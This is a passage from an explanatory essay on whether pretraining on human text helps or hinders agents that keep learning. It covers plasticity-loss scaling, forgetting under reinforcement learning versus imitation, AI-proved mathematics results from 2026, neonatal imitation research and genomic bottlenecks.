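In 2024, Dohare and colleagues considered a systematic study of large language models too expensive. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge have since studied small ones, with 5 million to 314 million parameters, in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026). They trained each model on 5 billion tokens of English, then 5 billion of Chinese, and so on through eight languages, repeating the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy.

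At first, practice in other languages made Vietnamese easier to learn. The largest model's score improved by more than 1.5%. Eventually, though, every model began to get worse at learning Vietnamese. This happened after the first cycle for the smallest model and after the seventh for one with 83 million parameters. The effect was fairly small, and it arrived later in larger models, following this approximate rule:

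T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83

P is the number of parameters, not counting the table that stores the vocabulary, and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before learning starts to deteriorate. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the deterioration by a factor of about 1.8. The rule predicts that deterioration will begin after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with one billion parameters and after about 9 trillion for one with seven billion. The first prediction fits reasonably well with the overtraining that Springer and colleagues found in a model of that size. For a trillion parameters, the rule gives about 540 trillion tokens, or 36 times as many as Meta used to train Llama-3-8B, but this extrapolates to a model 3,000 times as large as any trained in the study that produced the rule.

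The three smallest models also lost plasticity when the researchers mixed all eight languages together from the start, as in ordinary pretraining. This is the most direct evidence that pretraining itself can make a network a worse learner. But the loss seems to come more from training for a very long time than from training on human text, since the walking robot also lost plasticity. An agent that kept learning throughout a long life would presumably have the same problem unless its algorithm prevented it.

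### Reward makes a model forget less than imitation does

Pretrained models can learn from their own experience during a training run, as PriorZero's language model did. What they forget while doing so depends heavily on how they learn.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve maths problems, answer chemistry questions or use software tools. Some copies learned by imitation and others by reward. They then tested the copies on unrelated skills such as programming and common-sense reasoning. As the reward-trained copies improved at the new task, their scores on the unrelated skills hardly changed. The imitation-trained copies lost some of those skills whenever they improved as much, and in maths even a small improvement came with a sharp loss. Bansal and colleagues found the same difference.

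The best predictor of forgetting was how far a model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. This shift accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models.

Suppose a task has two correct answers. The base model gives the first 40% of the time, the second 10% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Reinforcement learning rewards both correct answers, so the model could end up giving them 80% and 20% of the time. This is a shift of 0.69 by the measure that developers use as a penalty. If a demonstrator always writes the second answer, a model that copies the demonstrator perfectly shifts by 2.30. Both models are always right, so the copying model's larger shift gains it nothing on this task.

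A network can gain this advantage without reward. In the image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would change the network least. A network trained to imitate those labels forgot even less than one trained by reward.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than imitation, in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. Training the model on answers it had just produced reduced forgetting, while dropping the KL penalty made little difference in most cases. Imitation caused much less forgetting when the researchers generated new answers from the current model before each pass through the training data, but using answers from the original model wasn't enough.

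A simulation in the same paper suggests that a model with a broad starting point forgets less when it learns something new. It represented old knowledge and a new task as two separate peaks in a probability distribution. A model that started with one peak had to move it to learn the new task. Its overlap with the old knowledge, which can range from 0 to 1, fell by 0.64 under imitation and by 0.70 under an update that resembles reinforcement learning. When the model started with two peaks, imitation reduced the overlap by 0.12, and the update resembling reinforcement learning left the old peak largely intact. A pretrained language model is probably more like the model with two peaks, since it can already do many things.

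These results are encouraging for building a lifelong learner from a language model, but they come from learning one task at a time, and a deployed agent would have to learn thousands. Staying close to the original model is also a limitation, because an agent that needs a new way of thinking may have to move further from it and forget more.

### Can developers add these methods to an existing model?

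Javed wants a new foundation model because today's models have learned their weights but not the step sizes to go with them. This is the strongest argument that existing language models are the wrong starting point, because it applies to the weights themselves and not just to a company's decision to freeze them.

He gave no experimental evidence for this claim, and it seems doubtful for at least half of the method. Continual backpropagation needs only a usefulness score and an age for each unit, and a program could start recording these at any time. Ash and Adams had already improved how trained image classifiers learn from further training by shrinking their weights and adding noise. Dohare and colleagues found that a similar treatment, repeated throughout training, preserved much of a network's plasticity.

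The claim therefore depends mainly on the step sizes. Developers might be able to learn these late, by training an existing model on a mixture of old and new material and reducing the step sizes of the weights whose changes did the most damage. Javed didn't explain why this would fail, but Kumar and colleagues' work on entangled networks suggests a possible reason. If many unrelated skills depend on the same weight, no step size can both protect those skills and let the network learn a new one. A network that learned its step sizes from the beginning might organise its knowledge differently.

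Some evidence supports a weaker version of the claim, that developers should pretrain differently if they want a model to keep learning. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite recent work in which penalizing large weights more strongly improved later plasticity but worsened the pretraining loss. A company that chooses its base model by loss alone might therefore choose one that learns less well later. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also cite an algorithm meant to prevent both forgetting and loss of plasticity in language models with more than a billion parameters. Its developers tested it on only eight tasks, which may be too few for loss of plasticity to appear.

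Sutton describes a real gap, but most of it seems to come from standard training algorithms and the practice of freezing models rather than from pretraining itself. The same algorithms ruined a robot that learned entirely from its own experience, while pretrained models have learned new tasks by reward and kept most of their old skills. Very long pretraining does appear to reduce plasticity somewhat. If Javed is right about existing models, their owners face expensive retraining.

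## What frontier systems built on language models have achieved

Language models have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, even though they do not learn after release. Most of these results date from the second half of 2026, and they test several of the critics' claims about what reinforcement learning can achieve when it starts from a pretrained model.

### Two problems no human had solved

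Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s, on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI published its own about four hours later, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026). The conjecture is that the permanent of a large square table is vastly harder to calculate than the determinant. Both are sums of the same products, except that some products in the determinant have a minus sign. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc.

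Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the bounds. For an n × n table, Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least about

exp(c · (ln n)^(4/3)) = n^(c · (ln n)^(1/3))

additions and multiplications, where c is a positive constant. The power of n keeps growing as n does, so the total eventually exceeds any fixed power of n, whereas a fixed power is enough for the determinant. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, so the true cost may be much higher than either bound.

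The invariant subspace problem is about Hilbert spaces, which extend ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions. The question is whether every bounded linear operator (a well-behaved rule for moving the points of such a space) maps some smaller closed subspace, other than the zero point alone, into itself. In December, Anthropic released a counterexample.

Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of the formal proof, which passed three separate checkers. The auditors also confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians already had counterexamples for Banach spaces, a more general kind of space, so a proof about those would not have been new.

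### What the companies have disclosed

Anthropic attributes both results to internal research versions of Claude. 张 reports that the model found the proof of VP ≠ VNP, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the invariant subspace paper and improved its presentation. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits an "internal frontier model" with the large batch of results the company released in October.

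Both companies say they pretrain their models and then train them with reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems and write code, among other things, while Pachocki gives most of the credit to pretraining. But outsiders don't know how much of the training text was written by people and how much was generated by programs, or how the companies divided their computation between the two stages. The mathematical results are therefore good evidence about the training process as a whole, but weak evidence of how much any one part contributed.

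At least one comparable result came from a publicly available model. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song used GPT-6.2 Astra to find a faster algorithm for minimum spanning trees, the sets of links that connect all the points in a network with the lowest total weight. Aaronson quotes them as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They then verified and simplified the argument.

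### Can these models only recombine what people wrote?

The 2026 results are very strong evidence that a model trained on human text can produce ideas that its training text lacks. Critics often say that such a model can only recombine that text. This is true if it means that each step of a proof follows known rules, but the same is true of human mathematicians.

The VP ≠ VNP proofs contain both old and new elements. Aaronson's early impression was that both compress calculations in a highly nontrivial way and then use diagonalization, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". Diagonalization means constructing something that differs from every item on a list. Neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme developed to attack a closely related question. 张 reports that Tom Gur, a Cambridge researcher, thinks the work goes far beyond earlier mathematical techniques.

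A stranger example is OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard even to solve approximately. Aaronson (2026), in *Shtetl-Optimized*, quotes messages from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She wrote that the model had invented a completely new code (a way of encoding information) rather than using either of the two that specialists would have recognised, and called it "some alien craziness". She suspects that a proof with a more natural code exists.

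After this, Javed's claim that today's systems totally lack the ability to invent abstractions looks too strong. He could fairly reply that the model did not store its new code in its weights, so the next time it needs the code, it may have to invent it again or read its own paper.

These results also count against the worry that models inherit human mistakes. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications by the method taught in school. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and mathematicians have since tried to determine ω, the lowest power possible. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that a power of 9/4 is achievable, and in November it released a proof that nothing lower is. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that colleagues had expressed extreme confidence over the decades that ω was 2. The model proved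 them wrong even though language models learn from the sort of papers and lectures they produced.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain problems are. So later training and search can overcome a belief that is common in the training text. This is easier in mathematics than in most subjects, because a proof is valid however unlikely its conclusion seemed, and a model that tries enough arguments can happen to find one that contradicts what it would otherwise predict. In a subject without a comparable test of correctness, the model might repeat the majority view.

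Sceptics could also attribute the results to how much searching was done. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). If each agent had worked independently with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, there would have been about a 63% chance that at least one succeeded, even though ordinary testing would rarely reveal such an ability.

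Even a success rate of 1 in 10,000 would be very high for a problem no one had solved. A network with random weights would have practically no chance of writing a correct page. The search was feasible because training had already concentrated the model's probability on sensible mathematics. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of that concentration came from pretraining and how much from reinforcement learning, so the results don't settle the debate about sharpening.

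These results also don't show a model working without the foundation of human research. In August 2026, a Claude model failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, but it raised the share of the zeta function's zeros proven to obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the model drew on decades of research by mathematicians. The company did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof, but its models had produced one by November.

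### Sutton's reply about mathematics

Sutton's answer to such results, which he gave Patel in 2025 before most of them appeared, is that mathematics is "more like standard planning" than like learning about the physical world. He developed the point in a 2026 conversation with Sequoia Capital. A program that plays a game has the rules for how the pieces move. In mathematics, it has the rules for which operations are allowed, and Lean can compute exactly what state of the proof each step leads to. Nobody supplies such rules for the physical world, so an agent has to learn what its actions do before it can plan with them.

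He is right that proving theorems can't show that a system is able to learn how an unfamiliar world works, but he makes the achievement sound easier than it is. Human mathematicians had the same rules for decades and struggled to decide what to try. If a proof takes 100 steps and each step offers ten plausible choices, there are 10¹⁰⁰ sequences to consider. Even a planner that has the exact rules needs an excellent way to pick out the promising sequences, and the trained network provides it.

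The comparison with games is also a problem for Sutton's side. If mathematics resembles Go, it should be one of the best places for a learner that starts from random weights, since the rules are exact and practice is easy to generate. Yet even AlphaProof started with human proofs. A system that reached research-level mathematics from the axioms alone would be strong evidence for their view, and it would not first have to deal with the difficulties of the physical world.

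### Where the world has to be learned

Proofs don't test how well language models cope with a world whose rules they have to learn, and Sutton wouldn't expect success at proofs to carry over to such a world. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, he cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that some advanced abilities are easy for computers while ordinary ones, such as moving and seeing, remain hard.

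Controlling a robot would be a more direct test. If a general-purpose language model could reliably operate a body it had never controlled, it would be hard to argue that it knows only what people would say. Sutton might not accept a test on a simulated robot, since he calls any simulation microscopic compared with the real world, where there is friction and a robot's motors wear.

In Minecraft, a fine-tuned version of the pretrained model Gemma 3 played better than a policy trained from random weights. This is a little evidence that general pretraining helps somewhat when an agent has to act in a world. A policy built on a video predictor played better still.

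That ranking fits the idea that language models are weakest on what human writing covers least. People rarely write down exactly where one object sits in relation to another, because anyone looking can see it. If so, the models have a gap in what they learned, which pretraining on video could partly fill. The gap wouldn't be evidence that pretraining on text made them less able to learn it.

### Tasks with and without a checker

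Sutton separates problems with known rules from worlds that an agent has to learn. Whether a program can grade the answer may matter just as much. Writing a good history book involves only text, but no program can reliably grade the result.

Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether a paper explains it well. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without help from another AI system, and said its citations were often irrelevant. OpenAI has promised better citations and exposition in future releases. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that, as of 20 November, no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed a retraction, but several without one had. The Riemann proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, and he expects mathematicians to take years to distil its ideas into a form they understand.

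If models prove things better than they explain them, reinforcement learning may be the reason. Companies can reward a model millions of times for passing an automatic check, but judging whether an explanation is illuminating costs more and is less reliable. This is weak evidence against pretraining, because an agent trained without human text would depend even more heavily on its rewards. A pretrained model has already learned something about what good explanations look like.

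Silver and Sutton propose rewarding real consequences, which might help with open-ended tasks. For example, a system could be rewarded for an explanation if students who read it can then solve new problems. Developers could use such rewards with a language model too.

### Has pretraining run out of text?

The evidence on the critics' prediction about data is less clear than either side suggests. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted a line with one bend to the losses of OpenAI's models, and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. This means that the typical probability a model gives to the correct token had been growing each year by about 2% of its previous level, and is now growing by about 17%. Kaplan has since published a curve for Anthropic's models, whose loss has also been falling.

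Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart, differed little. The larger GPT-4.5 was an exception. Most of OpenAI's progress in this slow period before the bend came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. So Silver and Sutton described OpenAI's base models quite accurately when they wrote in 2025 that progress from human data was slowing.

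They seem to have been wrong about how long the slowdown would last, and perhaps about its cause. A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and, once it solved the problem, could apply two years of accumulated research and a large stock of new computing power at once. The commenter doesn't claim to know this is true but considers it the best explanation so far. If it is right, text was not the bottleneck, but the recent pace is partly catching up and shouldn't last.

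OpenAI is more optimistic and expects further transformative abilities once loss falls to about 0.68 to 0.70, overfeed.news reports. At the recent pace, loss would take about five months to fall to 0.70 from 0.76, the level at which a model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

The figures may be unreliable. Newer models split text into tokens differently, which changes the loss per token even if the model predicts the text no better, and OpenAI may not have corrected for this. The test set is also small. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, although the blog post that reports his concern calls this unlikely.

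More importantly for the question of starting points, two broad indices of what finished systems can do have so far not shown the same acceleration as loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a hypothesis from METR, the evaluation organisation that published Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's analysis, about a possible reason. Models may differ in how well they use many output tokens when reasoning at length, which loss doesn't measure.

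Some limit certainly exists. The average loss on a body of text is the sum of two parts:

loss = H + D

H is the unpredictability of the text itself, and D is the additional error from the model's imperfect probabilities. Training can reduce D but not H, because even a perfect predictor can't determine which of two equally good names a programmer will choose for a variable. Loss therefore can't fall below H, even with unlimited text. Limited text makes D harder to reduce, but a better algorithm or a larger network can sometimes learn more from the same text. The published losses don't show which of these produced the recent gains, or how close OpenAI's models are to that limit.

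A system can also improve without a lower pretraining loss. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and he attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. So even if useful text ran out, companies could keep training their existing models with reinforcement learning. This is roughly what we would expect from Patel's fossil-fuel analogy, but it also supports Sutton's view that learning from consequences will matter more as human data matters less.

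### The missing competitor

All these achievements come from the approach that has received nearly all the money. OpenAI spent millions of dollars running a model on one mathematical problem, in addition to what it spent on training. DreamerV3 used a single graphics processor for each of its Minecraft runs. No one has given a learner that starts from random weights anything like the resources of a frontier language model, so the lack of similar achievements by such learners is weak evidence about what they could do.

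The results so far show that pretraining on human text doesn't prevent a system from going beyond human mathematics. They can't show that pretraining is the best way to get there, because Sutton's account of history also predicts that methods built on human knowledge will lead for a while. In 2016, just after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the case for starting with human games of Go would have looked just as good, but the following year AlphaGo Zero surpassed AlphaGo without learning from any human games.

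## What animals and children show about learning from scratch

People who argue that an agent can learn without human data usually point to animals, as well as to DeepMind's Go programs. Sutton told Patel that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and that language is "just a small veneer on the surface". He also said that animals have basic processes for learning to predict and for learning by trial and error, but that "there's no basic animal learning process called imitation". When Patel objected that children start by copying people, Sutton asked, "What about the first six months?"

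Karpathy gives the counterexample of a baby zebra, which can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. If it moved its muscles at random, as an untrained policy would, it "wouldn't get very far at all". He concludes that evolution gives animals a powerful starting point, which is why he calls pretraining "crappy evolution".

Sutton and Karpathy could both be right, because Sutton is describing how an animal learns during its life and Karpathy is describing what it is born with.

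### Do newborns imitate?

For decades, many psychologists would have said that Sutton was wrong about the first six months. *Enactivism and neonatal imitation* describes the experiment that persuaded them, published by Meltzoff and Moore in 1977. An adult showed infants aged 12 to 17 days a blank face for 90 seconds. The adult then stuck out their tongue, opened their mouth or pushed out their lips, four times in 15 seconds, and gave the infant 20 seconds to respond. Six students watched the videos without knowing which gesture the infant had seen, and ranked the gestures by how likely the infant was to be copying them.

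Meltzoff and Moore concluded that the infants were imitating. A baby can't see its own face, so imitation would require an inborn way of linking the sight of a movement to the feeling of making it.

But a baby might stick out its tongue at any lively face, and this looks like copying if the adult happens to be doing the same. Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016) tested for this with many more comparisons in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*. They recruited 106 infants and showed them 11 displays at 1, 3, 6 and 9 weeks of age. Nine were faces, hand movements and sounds that a baby might copy, and two were moving objects, such as a spoon coming out of a tube.

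The infants stuck out their tongues about as often when they saw a smile, a sad face or an open mouth as when they saw someone stick out a tongue. The study tested nine gestures at four ages, which gave 36 tests for imitation. In 14 of them, infants made the gesture significantly more often when they saw it than when they saw at least one of the other displays, so a smaller study that used that comparison could have reported imitation. In none of the 36 did they make the gesture significantly more often than in response to each of the other displays.

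Researchers still disagree about whether newborns imitate. *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* points out that most of the studies with negative results tested babies more than a week old, and that Meltzoff and colleagues found imitation of tongue protrusion when they reanalysed Oostenbroek and colleagues' data. *Does neonatal imitation exist?*, by Davis, Redshaw and colleagues, combined 336 results from 26 papers. On average, infants made the matching gesture more often, by 0.68 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. But the results depended heavily on who did the research. Six of 16 research groups consistently found imitation, and none of 13 differences in method explained why the others didn't. The least precise studies also reported the largest effects, which often happens when researchers leave negative results unpublished.

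Davis and colleagues don't rule out newborn imitation. Most of them also worked on the 2016 study, so they aren't neutral, but the pattern they found is what you would expect if newborns didn't imitate. Oostenbroek and colleagues suggest that imitation may first appear at six to eight months, which would make Sutton's choice of six months about right.

### Learning to copy

Heyes (2016), in *Imitation*, takes the negative result to mean that people learn to imitate. LMU Munich's *Origin of cultural learning* describes a study by Essler and colleagues (2023) that suggests how. The researchers observed mothers playing with their infants between the ages of 6 and 18 months, and concluded that babies learn to imitate because their parents imitate them. If a parent smiles back whenever a baby smiles, the baby can learn to associate the feeling of smiling with the sight of a smile. But the study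 was observational, and a sociable baby might also get its mother to copy it more.

If Heyes is right, then Sutton was right that imitation is not a basic process. It could still be important, just as reading is important without being basic. Shortly after their first birthday, children copy members of their own group more closely than outsiders, according to Powell and Spelke (2017). Children also over-imitate, copying steps that do nothing. If an adult waves a stick over a box before using it to open the box, many children will wave the stick too. Davis and colleagues note that other great apes usually aim for the same result without copying the exact actions, especially useless ones.

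Over-imitation makes sense when nobody can tell which steps matter, even though it looks foolish when the learner can see how the box works. Cassava, for example, contains cyanide, and many societies make it safe with a long routine of cutting, soaking and drying. The people who follow the routine often don't know why it works, and testing it by leaving out a step would be dangerous.

Patel put a similar argument to Sutton, drawing on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. To live on seals in the Arctic, a hunter has to know how to make bait, find the seal and prepare the meat safely. No one could work all this out alone, so each generation copies its elders and makes small changes. Sutton agreed, but still considered such copying "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning".

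People don't always need to copy others' actions to learn a skill from them. Caldwell and Millen (2009) had successive groups build the tallest tower they could from raw spaghetti. The towers improved just as much when each group saw only the previous group's finished tower as when it watched the builders at work. This weakens the case for imitation in the strict sense but not Patel's broader point, because the later groups still benefited from what earlier ones had discovered.

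Strict imitation seems to be rare in other species. The best evidence in apes comes from chimpanzees that people raised or trained, and claims about chimpanzees raised by their mothers are controversial. Copying sounds is more widespread and occurs in whales, dolphins and some birds. Sutton's claim is therefore roughly right about most animals, but it leaves out much of what made people unusual.

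### Watching is not the same as pretraining

Children who imitate others learn differently from a language model in pretraining. The model is given the exact action to take, because the next token is both what the writer did and what the model has to output. A child who hears a word doesn't receive the muscle commands that produced it. Karpathy agrees with Sutton on this, and writes that animals "are never teleoperated in training mode". The nearest thing he can think of is a parent holding a child's hand to guide a spoon.

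Sutton allowed that infants "may want to create the same sounds" as adults, but said that they have no examples of the movements required. OpenAI's Minecraft researchers had a similar problem with online videos, which didn't record the players' keypresses, so they trained another network to guess them. Children apparently find the right movements by trial and error, using what other people do as the target.

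Karpathy's closest equivalent for a language model is a form of reinforcement learning in which the prompt contains a problem and a person's worked solution, and the model is rewarded for solving the problem. So childhood is a good precedent for learning from other people, but a poor one for a long first stage of only learning from other people.

### How much a genome can hold

Many animals, like the zebra, can do a great deal soon after birth. Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning* that most animal behaviour is innate. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and even squirrels, Sutton's example, can jump from tree to tree within months. In one of Zador's best examples, closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and pups raised by a mother of another species still dig like their biological parents.

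An animal can't inherit its brain in the way that a reinforcement learning run inherits a base model, however, because the genome is too small. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each can take one of four forms, which is 2 bits, so the whole genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. Specifying which neuron a connection leads to takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. A complete list would therefore need

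10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

Listing every connection in a human brain would take about 600,000 times as much information as the genome can hold, even without the strength of each connection. People therefore have to inherit rules for growing the wiring, although a worm with 302 neurons can inherit the full wiring diagram.

The 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 takes up about 1.1 trillion bits at 16 bits per weight. That is almost 190 times the capacity of the genome, and all of it passes from pretraining to the next stage. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel told Karpathy that this difference undermines the comparison between pretraining and evolution. He said evolution gives us "the algorithm to find the knowledge", while pretraining provides the knowledge itself. (He put the genome at three gigabytes, about four times too much, but this doesn't affect his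 point.)

That is a good objection, though Patel states it too strongly. The calculation rules out a list of connections, but a short rule can describe a large and very specific network. Zador gives the example of "find the network that plays Go as well as possible", which fits in one line but would take a lot of computation to carry out. The burrowing mice also seem to have inherited knowledge.

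Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested how much skill a small genome can encode. They used a small network as the genome. It took the labels of any two units in a larger network and output the strength of the connection between them. They trained the large network briefly on handwritten digits, trained the small network to reproduce the resulting weights, rebuilt the large network from the small one, and repeated the cycle.

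The small network had 322 times fewer weights than the large one, but a large network built from it recognised 94% of new digits before any training of its own. Guessing would have scored 10%, and ordinary training reached about 98%.

But this head start didn't make the networks better learners. On colour photographs, a network built from a compressed version started at 76% accuracy and then improved no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same level. When trained on pictures of clothing instead, the digit network learned slightly more slowly than one with random weights.

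The result most relevant to language models came from taking a network trained on photographs and retraining it to read house numbers. Rebuilding its first two layers from the compressed version helped more than copying the original weights. Rebuilding the last two layers this way was worse than starting them at random. Early layers of an image network usually detect general features such as edges, while late ones are more specialised. The result therefore gives some support to Zador's suggestion that a narrow channel passes on what is general and leaves out the rest. It also resembles the case for keeping only a model's cognitive core, but these were small image classifiers that learned from labelled examples.

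Animals may also inherit goals. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscience researcher, argues in Patel's *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* that the brain's "secret sauce" is its reward functions. A simple preference might need few genes and still affect much of later learning. Zador notes that monkeys raised without seeing any faces prefer to look at faces when they first see them, and the monkeys could then learn individual faces for themselves. An engineer could build a similar preference into an AI system without using any human text.

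### Pretraining also produces a learner

Karpathy accepted that "some miraculous compression" separates evolution from pretraining, but replied that pretraining also gives a network the ability to learn from its context. For example, if you show a suitably trained network several points on a straight line and then the x-coordinate of another, it can work out the y-coordinate without any change to its weights. He recalled research suggesting that such a network does something like gradient descent internally as it processes the points.

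This makes the analogy much better. Evolution slowly produced brains that can learn quickly, much as pretraining slowly produced networks that can learn quickly from a prompt. Patel calculated that Llama 3's weights can store only about 0.07 bits for each token of its training text, whereas the model keeps about 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in its prompt, roughly 35 million times as much. Memory used isn't the same as information learned, but the gap fits Karpathy's description of a model's knowledge as a "hazy recollection" of its training text.

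Unlike a zebra's experience, a prompt makes no lasting change to a language model. The model's ability to learn quickly from a prompt also developed through pretraining on text, and skill at picking up patterns in text doesn't guarantee skill at learning from one's own actions.

### A strong prior, but not necessarily a human one

Animals don't start from scratch, and Zador explains why evolution would favour this. If two species end up equally capable, but one is born with 98% of its adult ability while the other starts at 50% and takes a month to catch up, more of the first will survive to reproduce. A squirrel's abilities are therefore no evidence that a network with random weights could learn everything it needs within one lifetime.

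Zador describes evolution as a kind of reinforcement learning in which the reward is the number of offspring. On this account, animals' inherited abilities come from the consequences of earlier behaviour rather than from imitation, so they aren't evidence for pretraining on human text. This favours Sutton, whose plan to start new robots as copies of experienced ones resembles evolution more closely than pretraining on web pages does, although a copied robot would inherit all its weights directly rather than through a genome.

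Evolution also used quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years, and Karpathy's case for pretraining is largely that nobody is going to repeat this. A laboratory might find a way for machines to learn from consequences with fewer resources, but we can't infer from the existence of squirrels how many fewer they would need.

Evolution and AI companies also took these steps in different orders. As Patel puts it, evolution first made an agent that learns from reward, and that agent could then choose to imitate. Companies began with imitation and are trying to turn the result into an agent. Like Sutton, Zador thought in 2019 that matching animals' abilities was the hard part, and that language and reasoning might be fairly easy to add once machines could match a mouse. Companies have since built systems that write fluently and prove famous theorems without matching a mouse first,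 so the biological order wasn't necessary, at least for those abilities. There is no example in nature of the reverse order, in which a learner starts with language and then acquires the skills of a mouse.

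## Tests that would decide between the two views

No agent in nature began with language, so only experiments can show how far such an agent could go. The most useful experiments are those where the two sides expect different results.

### General relativity from the physics of 1911

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a language model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. According to 张's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), Hassabis presented this as a test for AGI in New Delhi in February 2026. *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (虎嗅网, 2026) discusses a version in which the text stops in 1901 and the goal is special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. Patel used a cutoff of 1900 when he restated Sutton's case, and said on Sutton's behalf that the model would fail.

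The cutoff year for the training text determines how much of general relativity the model would have to work out itself. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and had argued that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. A model trained on text up to 1911 would still need to add curved spacetime and its equations, while a model trained on text up to 1900 would also have to come up with Einstein's earlier ideas.

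Tom Zahavy, a DeepMind researcher, also expects failure. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he argues that language models are good at finding patterns in many examples and are rapidly mastering proof, but can't invent a new explanation when there is little data. He thinks a model could work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but is "structurally incapable" of proposing them. He proposes a physically consistent world model that uses more than text, which is not an argument for starting from random weights.

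The view that pretraining is a good starting point implies that a sufficiently capable base model could produce general relativity after reinforcement learning had rewarded it for explaining observations. Supporters don't have to predict that a base model would do so on request, before that training.

One possible reward is Mercury's orbit. Its closest point to the sun moves round by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and astronomers knew this long before 1911. In general relativity, the extra rotation per orbit is

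6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

For the sun, GM/c² is about 1.48 kilometres. Mercury's average distance a is 57.9 million kilometres, and e, which measures how far its orbit is stretched, is 0.206. The result is 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians per orbit, or 43 arcseconds over the 415 orbits in a century.

But a model could match this number with a bad theory. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall did so by changing the exponent in Newton's law of gravity from 2 to 2.00000016. If the exponent is 2 + δ, an orbit rotates by roughly πδ per revolution, which is 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians for Hall's value. Examiners would therefore need to hold back a second result, such as the bending of starlight near the sun. General relativity predicts about twice the bending that Einstein calculated in 1911, and Hall's adjustment does not explain the difference.

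An experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues shows that this danger is real. They gave an orbital-mechanics model simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. According to 张, the model produced a different wrong law for each system. The model had learned from orbits rather than human writing, so inherited concepts can't explain the failure.

### Models that have read only old text

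Several groups trained language models on old text in 2025 and 2026. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, compared five of them, including their own TypewriterLM:

| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Easy science questions | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 30.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 billion | 33.9% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
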